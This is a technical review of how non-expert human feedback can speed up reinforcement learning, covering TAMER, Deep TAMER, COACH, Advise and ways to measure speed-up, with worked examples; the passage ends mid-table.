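# Non-expert human advice for speeding up reinforcement learning

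## What advice is, where it enters learning, and how speed-up is defined

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a number that scores the result, and over many attempts the agent shifts towards actions that bring higher total scores. The agent doesn't need examples of correct behaviour, but it can need an enormous number of attempts. Human advice is one way to reduce that number. A person watches the agent train and judges its actions, suggests actions, compares its attempts or temporarily takes control. Researchers call this interactive, or human-in-the-loop, reinforcement learning.

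Taylor (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* that every reinforcement learning project already involves people, because somebody has to choose the task and write the reward. People without technical training can also help speed up the learning. In most work on human advice, the environment has its own reward and advice only helps the agent find it sooner. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that training language models on human preferences is different, because no such reward exists and human judgement supplies the goal.

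### Learning on a small grid

In a simple example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a five-by-five grid, and the goal is in the top right. Each square is a state. In each state the agent has four actions (up, down, left, right), and a move into a wall leaves it in the same square. The task reward is 1 for the move that reaches the goal and 0 for every other move. Reaching the goal ends the attempt, which is called an episode. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policies reach the goal in eight moves.

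To find such a policy the agent can keep a table of action values. Q(s,a) is the estimated total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Later rewards count for less: with a discount of 0.9 per move, the last move before the goal is worth 1 and a correct first move is worth 0.9 to the seventh power, about 0.48. Given the true values, the agent need only take the highest-valued action in every square. Q-learning, a standard method, starts the table at zero and corrects one entry after each move:

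$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, γ is the discount factor, and α is the step size, for example 0.2. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and the estimate based on the latest move.

Suppose the agent stands just left of the goal and moves right. The entry for that move becomes 0 + 0.2 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.2. On the next successful run, the move into that square earns no reward, but it leads to a state whose best action now has a value of 0.2, so its entry becomes 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the agent takes the same eight-move route every time, value spreads back one move per success, so the first move keeps its value of zero until the eighth success.

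The first success also takes a long time. Until then every entry is zero, so the agent chooses moves at random, and on this board a random walk takes about 107 moves on average to reach the far corner. Once the values differ, the agent must still occasionally try moves that look worse, in case they turn out to be better. Small updates to the values also slow learning. *Q-learning*, in the online textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, follows a loop of five actions with a single reward of 10. With a step size that averages all past experience, the value of the first action is converging to 11.85 but is only 4.63 after a thousand repetitions.

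A robot with a camera cannot keep a table with a row for every possible image. Instead, a neural network called the critic estimates the action values, and training pushes the policy, usually a second network, towards actions with high estimated values. Such systems also keep a replay buffer, a store of past moves with their rewards and outcomes that the agent samples repeatedly. On the grid, seven replays of one successful run would carry value back to the start without any new moves. Because Q-learning can also learn from moves that its own policy would not have made, the buffer can include a person's moves alongside the agent's.

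### Four kinds of advice

Evaluative feedback requires the least from the trainer, at least in theory. The trainer judges what the agent has just done by pressing a button for "right" or "wrong" or by giving a score. Someone who could not solve the task may still recognise a good move. But the feedback carries little information. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) notes that "wrong" after a step to the left leaves three other directions open, and the agent still has to find the right one by trying. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) explains that feedback also arrives late, after a move or a whole sequence of moves, and the program has to work out which of these the trainer is judging.

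With action advice, the trainer names the move that the agent should make next or should have made. On the grid, choosing one of four directions conveys two bits of information, while "correct" or "incorrect" conveys one. But the trainer has to know the correct move in that state and give it in time. *CueLearner* (2025) uses a compromise called relative feedback, in which the trainer picks from a few simple options to indicate how an action should change, such as more to the left, without having to know the best action.

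In the only direct trial among these sources, novices did better at recommending actions than at evaluating them, although this reasoning suggests they should find evaluation easier. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) recruited twenty university students with no experience of machine learning to advise an agent learning Mountain Car, a simulation in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to build up speed and climb a hill. Ten students judged the car's last action and ten recommended left or right, with half a second per step to press a key. The recommendations were almost twice as accurate as the judgements, and the students who gave them advised on more than twice as many steps.

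Delay probably caused the accuracy gap. The best action in Mountain Car rarely changes from one moment to the next, so a late "go right" is usually still correct, while a late "wrong" gets applied to a different action. The accuracy gap is far too large to be chance (a t-score of 14.6). The gap in how often people advised is less certain, because Bignold and colleagues accepted anything up to p = 0.1146 as significant, and that was the p-value of one of their own comparisons. They had also explained the winning strategy to everyone beforehand, so the trial doesn't show what happens when trainers don't know the solution, which is when evaluation should have an advantage.

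A trainer can also compare two attempts, or two situations that the agent reached, and pick the better one. Najar and Chetouani count this as a form of evaluative feedback, but the trainer does not have to keep pace with a running agent or assign a number. Taylor lists comparisons, along with positive and negative feedback, among the things a layperson can usefully provide. The drawback is that one answer covers a long stretch of behaviour and does not identify which part was better.

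Takeovers require the most work from the trainer, who has to take the controls and steer the agent out of trouble. This takes continuous attention and some skill, though how much skill depends on the task. In Taylor's example, the person who can demonstrate flying a plane is a pilot. But a takeover provides both the corrective actions and the judgement that the agent was doing badly enough for someone to step in. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a robot-learning paper, criticises systems that keep the actions as data but make no explicit use of the judgement.

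### Where advice enters

Anyone designing a system has to choose both the kind of advice and how the program uses it, because the first choice does not determine the second. Bignold and colleagues follow the common practice of pairing evaluation with changes to the reward, and recommendations with changes to the policy. But Najar and Chetouani, who sort earlier methods by the stage of learning that the advice affects, find some that apply evaluative feedback to the reward, others to the action values, and others to the policy.

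The most obvious place is the reward. The program turns approval into a number and adds it to the task reward, a practice called reward shaping, and the usual update does the rest. This helps most where task rewards are rare, because the agent has something to learn from before it ever reaches the goal. It can also go badly wrong. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step away, and the agent is one square short of finishing. Finishing pays 2: the task reward plus one approval. Stepping back and forward again for ever pays 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which at a discount of 0.9 adds up to about 4.7. The update will teach the agent to shuttle. (Potential-based shaping, a restriction on the form of the extra reward, rules out such loops.)

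The problem comes from treating approval as another reward, so that expected future approval raises the value of earlier actions. Approval can instead be added directly to the action values, as a judgment of one action in one state. Setting the discount factor for the human signal to zero does this, because later praise then adds nothing to the value of a step back. Najar and Chetouani cite experiments in which this interpretation of human feedback worked better.

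Or the advice can leave both reward and values alone and act only on the choice of action. This is policy shaping. In one simple version the agent takes the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + \beta\,\hat{H}(s,a)$$

where Ĥ is a learned prediction of the trainer's approval and β is a weight that shrinks over time. The sum serves only for choosing. On the empty grid, where every Q is zero, the trainer's opinion decides everything; as the agent gathers rewards of its own and β falls, the task reward takes over.

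Advice can also guide exploration more loosely, by sending the agent to a promising region or narrowing the moves it considers. The agent then learns from what happens there. In some systems that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi survey, the user points at an object on the screen and the agent heads for it. A bad hint of this kind wastes moves but doesn't add false numbers to the value table. However, Bignold and colleagues warn that if advice keeps the agent away from the best actions, it may never find the best policy. The boundary between this approach and policy shaping is unclear. Some researchers describe ruling out an action that the trainer has called bad as policy shaping, while Arzate Cruz and Igarashi classify it as exploration.

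With takeovers, advice can also enter learning through stored experience. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms, saves each human correction in both the store of demonstrations and the store of the robot's own practice. The critic then learns from the correction many times. Some systems also use the reward, counting the start of a takeover as a penalty, so the trainer's corrections need not be very good. *ReF-HIL* reports that storing rescues can raise the estimated value of the robot's mistakes. This can happen when a person recovers from a mistake and the attempt succeeds, because value from the success is passed back to every earlier step, including the mistake.

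Other kinds of advice can also be stored and reused. Most methods that combine advice with neural networks use a suggestion once, in the state where it was given, and then discard it. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, store each suggested action with a compressed description of the moments leading up to it, and reuse it in similar situations. They report better learning early in training. However, their trainer was a simulated teacher that offered advice at a fixed frequency of 0.5 and an accuracy of either 100 or 90 per cent, which few people could sustain for thousands of episodes.

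### Measuring the speed-up

A claim of faster learning can mean several things, including better performance early in training. All of them are based on a learning curve, which plots performance against the amount of training. The usual measures come from research on transfer learning, where an agent reuses experience from an earlier task. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) describes these measures and their faults.

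- Early advantage is the lead at the start of training. Taylor and Stone's version, called jumpstart, compares agents before either has practised the task, which is no use for advice that arrives during practice. *An Optimization Framework for Task Sequencing in Curriculum Learning* (2019) has a form that suits advice better, the average reward over the first D episodes. It depends on D, and an agent can lead early without ever becoming good.
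- Time to threshold is the amount of training needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In the notation of *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) it is the smallest t for which h(t) ≥ τ, where h is the learning curve and τ the level. Somebody has to choose τ.
- Area under the learning curve is the total performance over the whole of training. In practice researchers often average the recorded points. It depends on when training stops.
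- Final performance is the level at which the curve flattens out. It ignores speed altogether, and it can be hard to tell whether a curve has really gone flat.

All four assume that the horizontal axis is already defined. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) asks whether training that took place before the curve begins should be included in the training total or left out as already done. The same question applies to the simulated teacher of Liang and Cruz, a network that needed 5,000 episodes of training on each task, and to the hours a human trainer puts in. Some papers, such as *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), at least count the pieces of advice.

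The measures can give very different results for the same pair of agents. In a hypothetical example, two agents learn the same task, one with advice and one alone, and each agent's success rate is measured after every hundred episodes.

| Episodes | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With advice | 0 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 78 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
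| Alone | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 45 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 95 |

Over the first three tests after training begins, the advised agent averages 57 per cent and the unadvised agent 12. By the end, the advised agent is behind, at 80 per cent against 95. Perhaps the trainer taught it a decent route and it stopped looking for a better one.

The speed-up measured by time to threshold depends on the threshold chosen. At 50 per cent, the advised agent needs 200 episodes and the unadvised agent needs 500, so advice makes learning 2.5 times as fast. At 75 per cent, they need 400 and 500 episodes, a ratio of 1.25. At 80 per cent, both need 600 episodes, and at 90 per cent, the advised agent never reaches the threshold.

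The agent given advice has the larger area under its curve, with an average of 63 per cent against 48 for the agent that learned alone. As a ratio, that is an improvement of 29 per cent. Taylor and Stone caution that this ratio depends on how the task is scored. If both agents received ten extra points on every test, the improvement would drop to 24 per cent, though neither would have behaved differently. The result also depends on how long the agents are tested. If both curves stay flat after episode 800, the agent that learned alone gains fifteen points on the other at every further test, and by episode 1,700 it has the larger area.

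## TAMER: learning from a trainer's approval and disapproval

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin built an agent that learns only from a trainer, who presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. They introduced it in *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". The agent learns to predict which actions its trainer will approve of and takes those, ignoring the task reward.

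*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) argues that the signal from a trainer who understands the task already accounts for a move's long-term effects. Someone who disapproves of a badly placed Tetris piece, for example, is thinking of the trouble it will cause several pieces later. An ordinary agent has to work out which of its many past moves earned a delayed reward, but a TAMER agent can leave that judgment to the trainer. It therefore doesn't need to add up future approval, and in effect it uses a discount factor of zero. This reduces the problem to supervised learning, which fits a function to labelled examples. Each example is a state and an action, and the label is the trainer's signal.

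### From a key press to a choice of action

Knox and Stone write H(s,a) for the approval that the trainer would give to action a in state s, and Ĥ(s,a) for the agent's estimate of it. In their experiments the estimate was a weighted sum of features of the state and action, Ĥ = w · f, and it started at zero. At every time step the agent does the following:

1. It checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since the last step. Approval gives a positive number h and disapproval a negative one.
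2. If so, it subtracts its own prediction from h and shifts the weights w a little to reduce the error. If not, it leaves the weights alone, because a silent trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention.
3. It takes the action with the highest Ĥ in the current state.

The agent makes no random moves. If the trainer keeps disapproving of the action with the highest predicted approval, that prediction eventually drops below the prediction for another action, and the agent tries that one instead. Knox and Stone found that this gave enough exploration for their tasks, but they note that it can fail when the trainer doesn't know about a good action.

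People's slow reactions can complicate the first step. In Tetris the agent placed less than one piece per second, so a key press clearly referred to the latest piece. In Mountain Car the agent chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, so it had taken several more actions before a trainer could respond.

Knox and Stone's solution was to spread each signal over the recent past. They described the trainer's delay by a probability density g, and gave each recent step a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer meant that step:

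$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} g(x)\,dx$$

Here step i began $t_i$ seconds before the key press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it. The density is always zero below 0.2 seconds, since studies of reaction times suggest nobody responds faster than that. For Mountain Car, the density is uniform between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds.

Suppose a key press arrives just as a step ends. That step covers the last 0.15 seconds, too recent for the trainer to have reacted to, and gets no credit. The step before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago. Only 0.10 seconds of it falls inside the window, which is 0.4 seconds long, so its share is 0.25. The two steps before that lie wholly inside the window and get 0.375 each. The agent then blends the features of these steps in the same proportions, $\bar f = \sum_i c_i f_i$, and corrects its prediction for the blend:

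$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w\cdot\bar f)\,\bar f$$

Some of the credit will go to the wrong step, but these errors should tend to even out over many key presses if the assumed window roughly matches the trainer's real delay.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of the Tetris trainers could not program, and four of the Mountain Car trainers had no background in computer science. Knox and Stone told the trainers nothing about how the agent learned, but explained how the game was scored and asked them to train for the highest score.

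In Tetris, TAMER agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by their third game. The closest rival among earlier methods that estimated values cleared about 5 lines at that stage and needed about 120 games to reach its peak of 50. TAMER therefore reached 50 lines about forty times as fast. Methods that search directly for a good policy do better when the threshold is a few hundred lines. They learned nothing in their first hundred games or more, but the best of them eventually cleared 586,103 lines per game. Most TAMER trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent any further.

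These figures come from each trainer's third attempt, and the count of games leaves out the two practice runs. But in their instructions to trainers from outside computer science, Knox and Stone allowed only about 10 minutes for practice and about 15 for the real session.

The Mountain Car results were closer. The comparison was also more careful, because Knox and Stone ran the unadvised agents themselves. These agents used SARSA(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates each action value towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next. One version was tuned for the best total over 3 episodes and the other for the best over 20. The TAMER agents did better than the first version throughout. They beat the second for about five episodes, then matched it. The agents of the best five trainers beat every unadvised agent, while those of the worst five did somewhat worse than the version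 tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better, but four people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Deep TAMER and Atari Bowling

A weighted sum of hand-picked features works poorly on a screen full of pixels. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a neural network and tested the new version on the Atari game Bowling. The player positions a figure, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way down the lane. Deep reinforcement learning systems that had trained for days scored only 35 to 70 out of 270, probably because the game gives rewards so rarely.

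The agent's input was the last two screens, or 51,200 numbers. A network with that many inputs can't learn from a few hundred key presses, so Warnell and colleagues trained most of it beforehand, without a trainer. They let an agent play at random and taught a network to compress the screens into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct them. Only a small network that took those 100 numbers as input had to learn from people.

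They also made each key press count more than once. Trainers gave about one signal for every 25 time steps, at 20 steps a second. The agent stored each signal with the steps it might refer to, and drew on this store for an extra update every 10 steps. (GUIDE, a later system that 50 untrained people tried out, has trainers score continuously instead.) Each stored pair of action and signal had its own error to reduce:

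$$\ell = c\,[\hat H(s,a) - h]^2$$

The weight c is again the probability that the trainer meant that action. Here the window had to extend to 4 seconds, because trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell and so gave feedback 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. When Warnell and colleagues tried a delay curve that Knox and Stone had suggested, with most of its weight on the first second, the agents learned less well. The right window depends on both the trainer's reaction time and how soon the trainer can see the result of an action.

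Nine people, whose backgrounds Warnell and colleagues don't describe, each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes. After 7 minutes the agents' average score had passed the trainers' average. After 15 it had passed a professional game tester's, and six of the nine agents played better than their trainers. Judging a shot is evidently easier than bowling well. Two standard deep reinforcement learning methods learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes.

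Agents using the original TAMER on the same screens also failed, so the changes mattered. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the network, the pre-training, the store of signals and the error formula all differed. It also covers only one game, in which every throw produces a visible result within seconds. The 15 minutes don't include the pre-training or the trainer's practice.

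### Combining approval with the task reward

In both Tetris and Mountain Car, the trained agents improved quickly and then stopped. We would expect this of an agent that learns only from approval, since nothing pushes it to improve once its trainer is satisfied. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) described human feedback as rich but flawed and the task reward as poor but flawless, and looked for ways to combine the two, which they called TAMER+RL.

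They worked in two stages. A person first trained a TAMER agent on Mountain Car. Then the trainer left, Ĥ stayed fixed, and a SARSA(λ) agent learned from the task reward for 500 episodes with Ĥ as an aid. Knox and Stone compared eight ways of providing that aid, three of which became standard. The first is reward shaping:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + w\,\hat H(s,a)$$

The second, later called action biasing, is the simple version of policy shaping given earlier. The agent takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + wĤ(s,a).

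The third, control sharing, lets the TAMER agent choose outright some of the time:

$$P\big(a = \arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)\big) = p$$

Otherwise the learner chooses as usual. The human influence fades in all three because Knox and Stone multiplied w or p by 0.98 after every episode, so it halved about every 34 episodes and fell below 2 per cent of its starting value by episode 200.

They ran each combination at least 30 times with each of two trained models, one from the best of the nineteen trainers and one from a trainer ranked in the middle. The table compares each combination's total reward over 500 episodes with that of SARSA(λ) alone.

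| How Ĥ enters | Total reward compared with SARSA(λ) alone |
|---|---|
| Action biasing | Highest of the eight with both models |
| Control sharing | Second highest |
| Reward shaping with a fading weight | Higher with both models |
| Permanent addition to the action values, in updates as well as choices | Higher with both models, for one choice of starting values |
| Starting values copied from Ĥ | No consistent gain |
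| Potential-based shaping | Little effect |
| Extra action, "do what TAMER would do" | Higher with the best trainer's model, much lower with the middling one |
| Extra input feature | Lower |

The two successful methods, action biasing and control sharing, influenced the agent's choice of actions at first and then withdrew that influence. With the best trainer's model, only these two earned more reward over the 500 episodes than the plain TAMER agent did. Action biasing did better than control sharing, perhaps because it lets a strong value estimate override the trainer's preference, whereas control sharing ignores the agent's estimates whenever it lets the trainer's model choose.

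The gains also held up when SARSA(λ) alone was given 1,000 episodes. It finished at an average of about 103 steps to the goal with one set of starting values and 99 with the other. Almost all the combinations that had beaten it at 500 episodes were still ahead, so they reached that level at least twice as fast, not counting the trainer's session.

Starting values made an unexpected difference. Every step in Mountain Car gives a reward of −1, so starting values of zero are too high, and the value of each action falls after the agent tries it. This helps an agent learning on its own, because it leads the agent to try other actions. But it hurts an advised agent, because the advised actions lose value first and the untried ones begin to look better. Nearly all the combinations worked better when values started at about −120, roughly the total reward a decent policy gets.

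These results come from one task, one learning algorithm and two trainers' models, and Knox and Stone reported the best of several settings for each combination. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) moved on to agents that learn from the trainer and the task at the same time. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a later extension of the idea to deep networks, DQN-TAMER, which trains a deep Q-learning agent alongside a TAMER agent and acts on a weighted average of their policies.

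### When praise pays for going in circles

Reward shaping did well in that comparison, but its weight faded over time and the agent lost a point for every step. Without such safeguards, praise can teach an agent to avoid finishing the task. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed this on an eight-by-five grid. A simulated teacher gave +1 for every correct move, −1 for entering a forbidden square, +5 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else, as a conscientious person might. A Q-learning agent that treated these numbers as its reward, with a discount of 0.99, performed badly because it kept delaying the end of the episode.

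As in the earlier example of the shuttling agent, finishing from one square away earns less reward (at most 6) than stepping back and forth forever (about 50). This happens even though the teacher never praised a wrong move, because reaching the goal ends the praise. If the praise never ended, the agent would gain nothing by circling. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) point out in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that an agent receiving 1 for each correct move and 0 for each wrong one maximises its total by always being correct. At a discount of 0.99, always moving correctly gives a total of 100, while going back and forth gives only about 50. But most tasks that people want done have an end, so the praise stops when the agent completes them.

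There is a form of extra reward that can't cause this problem. As Knox and Stone recount in their 2010 paper, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that, if an unchanging bonus is to be guaranteed not to alter the set of best policies, it must be a difference between the potentials of two states. In its general form, with discounting, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)$$

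where φ is any function that gives each state a number, with zero for the end of the episode. To see why this works, add up the discounted bonuses along a route:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,[\gamma\varphi(s_{t+1}) - \varphi(s_t)] = \gamma^T\varphi(s_T) - \varphi(s_0)$$

The intermediate terms cancel. The first term on the right is zero if the route ends at the goal, and shrinks to zero if the route never ends. The total is therefore −φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every action value in state s changes by the same amount, −φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

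On the same grid, the potential could be minus the number of moves to the goal. From one square away, finishing gives a bonus of 0.99 × 0 + 1 = 1. Stepping away gives a bonus of −0.98 and stepping back gives 1.01, and the discounted sum of repeating these two moves forever is also 1. Since the bonuses are equal, the 5 points for reaching the goal make finishing the better choice.

Keeping this guarantee seems to mean losing most of the useful information in the trainer's feedback, because a potential can rate states but can't favour one action over another within a state. Knox and Stone built such a potential by giving each state the highest approval that Ĥ predicted there, and it had less influence than any of their other seven methods. They concluded that human feedback mostly indicates which action is better, but they acknowledge that trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which uses only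 that information.

Loops can also arise without praise. Golivand, Shindo and colleagues reported one in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using a version of the Atari game Kangaroo with the enemies removed. The player climbs ladders to reach a baby kangaroo at the top. The researchers gave the agent a rule of their own, "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", and enforced it by raising the action value of "up" whenever the agent was on a ladder. The agent began to climb down ladders to climb them again.

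Q-learning computes the value of each action from the best value in the next state, so an inflated value spreads to the actions that lead to that state, even though the rule itself is harmless and no one had changed the reward. Suppose that walking on from the top of a ladder is worth 8 and the discount is 0.9. The true value of the last step up is then 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If the advice raises it to 10, stepping back down onto the ladder appears to be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than 8, so the agent turns back. Action biasing avoids this because its bonus affects only the choice of action, not the update.

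Golivand and colleagues report scores that show less damage than this account suggests. They counted how many sensible rules, written by the language model GPT-5, the final policy obeyed. Without enemies, the agent obeyed all three rules both with no advice and with the ladder advice alone. It dropped to two only when they combined the advice with reward shaping. Still, the advice didn't help in a task the agent could already learn. With a monkey in the game, the agent obeyed one of four rules when given fixed advice. When it could instead ask an expert up to three times about the states where it was most uncertain, it obeyed three, and it obeyed all four if the expert also named the facts that mattered.

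### Feedback relative to the agent's skill, and COACH

TAMER treats approval as a fixed property of an action in a state. MacGlashan and colleagues doubted that people give feedback this way. A trainer may compare an agent's action with what the agent could do before, just as a parent cheers a toddler's first steps but ignores the same steps a year later.

To test this, they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. After each step, the worker gave feedback by moving a slider between −50 and 50. The feedback had no effect on the dog. In the first two episodes, some workers saw it walk straight through the forbidden squares, some saw it take a safe but roundabout route, and some saw it take the best route. In the third and last episode, all of them saw it take the same roundabout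 route.

For the same first step of that last episode, trainers gave the improving dog average feedback of +9.8, the unchanged dog −18.3 and the worsening dog −10.8. The improving dog's feedback differed reliably from that of both other dogs. So trainers can praise or blame the same action depending on the learner's history, at least when they know that history as clearly as these trainers did.

In TAMER, praise that shrinks as the agent improves can act as punishment. Suppose a trainer has rewarded a robot so much for staying still that Ĥ predicts 5 for staying and 4.5 for driving forward. If the trainer then gives +1 for staying, the error is −4, and with a step size of 0.2 the prediction drops to 4.2, so the robot drives forward. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a real robot. Knox and Stone had expected trainers to raise their standards and chose a model that could keep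 adjusting, but here the adjustment makes the robot abandon the behavior the trainer is praising.

The reply is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It reads feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than what the agent does on average in that state:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here π is the agent's current policy, and V is the average of its action values, weighted by how often it takes each action. Suppose two actions have values of 0.8 and 0.4. If the agent picks each half the time, V is 0.6 and the better action has an advantage of 0.2. If it picks the better one 90% of the time, V is 0.76 and the advantage falls to 0.04. When it always picks the better one, the advantage is zero, so the trainer is right to stop giving feedback.

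Many reinforcement learning methods already improve a policy with an estimate of the advantage, which they get from a critic. COACH puts the person in the critic's place. With f for the feedback and θ for the adjustable numbers in the policy, the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}\,f$$

Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves its likelihood unchanged. The learner does not compare feedback with a predicted reward, so even a weak +1 strengthens the behaviour.

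The dog experiment supports the idea behind COACH better than it supports the formula. It is evidence against fixed approval, but it doesn't show that people report advantages. The unchanged dog always took the roundabout route, so its first step had an advantage of zero. By the formula, workers should have been neutral about that step, but they punished it, on average at least as harshly as they punished the dog that had got worse. Perhaps they were punishing the lack of progress.

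COACH also allows for delay by assigning feedback to the action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier and, through a fading record called an eligibility trace, to the actions before it. On a wheeled TurtleBot robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, ordinary feedback of +1 or −1 faded by 5 per cent per step, so an action two-thirds of a second earlier than that got about a third of the weight. A reward of +4 faded so slowly that actions ten seconds back got 97 per cent. With these settings the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them and failed at the two that required combining earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the experiment didn't test non-experts, and no robot learned without advice for comparison.

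In simulation, MacGlashan and colleagues gave three kinds of artificial feedback to three learners and ran each pairing 99 times on the eight-by-five grid.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
| +1 for each correct move | Fell into loops | Slightly the best | Learned well |
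| Advantage | Mostly floundered; 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each learner did best with the feedback its designers had assumed. The proof that COACH settles on a good policy also covers only the kind of feedback COACH assumes. Shah and colleagues showed that with other kinds it can settle on a worse policy because it ignores the discount factor. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. Left is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH always goes left because it behaves as if the factor were 1. They proved that a corrected version, E-COACH, converges for all three kinds of feedback if the trainer is consistent, though possibly only to a local optimum.

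Karalus and Lindner (2021) wrote in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* that it was still an open question which kind of feedback people actually give. They tested their own extension of TAMER only on a simulated teacher. Zhang and colleagues also cover Advise, a method that treats "right" and "wrong" as evidence about the best action. There may be no single answer, since they conclude that feedback can vary with the task and the trainer, and that the instructions trainers receive can change it.

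## Advise: reading "right" and "wrong" as evidence about the best action

TAMER and COACH both turn a key press into a number and learn from its size. Advise instead treats each "right" or "wrong" as a statement about the best action from someone who may be mistaken. To calculate how much weight to give the statement, it needs only the probability that the trainer is correct. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced Advise in *Policy Shaping* (2013), which gave policy shaping its name. They saw no principled way to decide whether "yes, that's right" should be a reward of +1 or +100, and earlier researchers had usually chosen the value by hand for each task.

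### From labels to a choice of action

Two numbers describe the trainer. The likelihood L is the probability that the trainer comments on an action at all. The consistency C is the probability that a comment agrees with the best policy. A trainer with C = 1 never makes a mistake, and one with C = 0.5 does no better than chance.

Take one action in one state, which the trainer has called "right" u times and "wrong" v times. If the action is good, each "right" had probability C and each "wrong" had probability 1 − C, so the probability of getting these labels is proportional to $C^u(1-C)^v$. If the action is bad, the two probabilities swap places and the result is $(1-C)^u C^v$. Before any labels arrive, Advise assumes a 50 per cent chance that the action is good. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

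$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^u(1-C)^v}{C^u(1-C)^v + (1-C)^u C^v} = \frac{C^D}{C^D + (1-C)^D}$$

where D = u − v. (The last step divides top and bottom by $C^v(1-C)^v$.) Only the difference matters, so twelve "rights" and ten "wrongs" count the same as two "rights" alone.

With D = 2 and C = 0.8, the probability that the action is good is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. With C = 0.55, it is 0.3025 / (0.3025 + 0.2025), or 0.60. An action without labels stays at 0.5 for any C.

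The agent also learns from the task reward. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a bell curve for each action value instead of a single estimate. To choose an action, the agent draws one value from each curve and notes which action has the highest. Over many draws, the share in which an action has the highest value is the agent's own estimate of the probability that it is best. Advise multiplies that share by the trainer's probability for the same action, then rescales the products to add up to 1. This is the correct way to combine two sources of evidence if their errors are independent.

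Suppose the agent's own experience gives action A a 40 per cent chance of being best and action B a 60 per cent chance. The trainer has called A "right" twice and has never commented on B. With C = 0.8, A gets 0.4 × 0.94 = 0.376 and B gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so after rescaling the agent picks A 56 per cent of the time. With C = 0.55, it picks A 44 per cent of the time.

This version allows any number of actions to be good. For their experiments, Griffith and colleagues used a stricter one, which assumes that each state has a single best action and that the trainer knows it. Praise for A is then also evidence against B. The trainer's weight for action a becomes

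$$\pi_F(a) \propto C^{D_a}(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a} D_j} \propto \left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{D_a}$$

Each additional "right" multiplies the action's weight by C/(1 − C), which is 4 when C is 0.8 and about 1.2 when C is 0.55. The same two labels now have a much larger effect:

| Chance of choosing A (40% without labels) | C = 0.8 | C = 0.55 |
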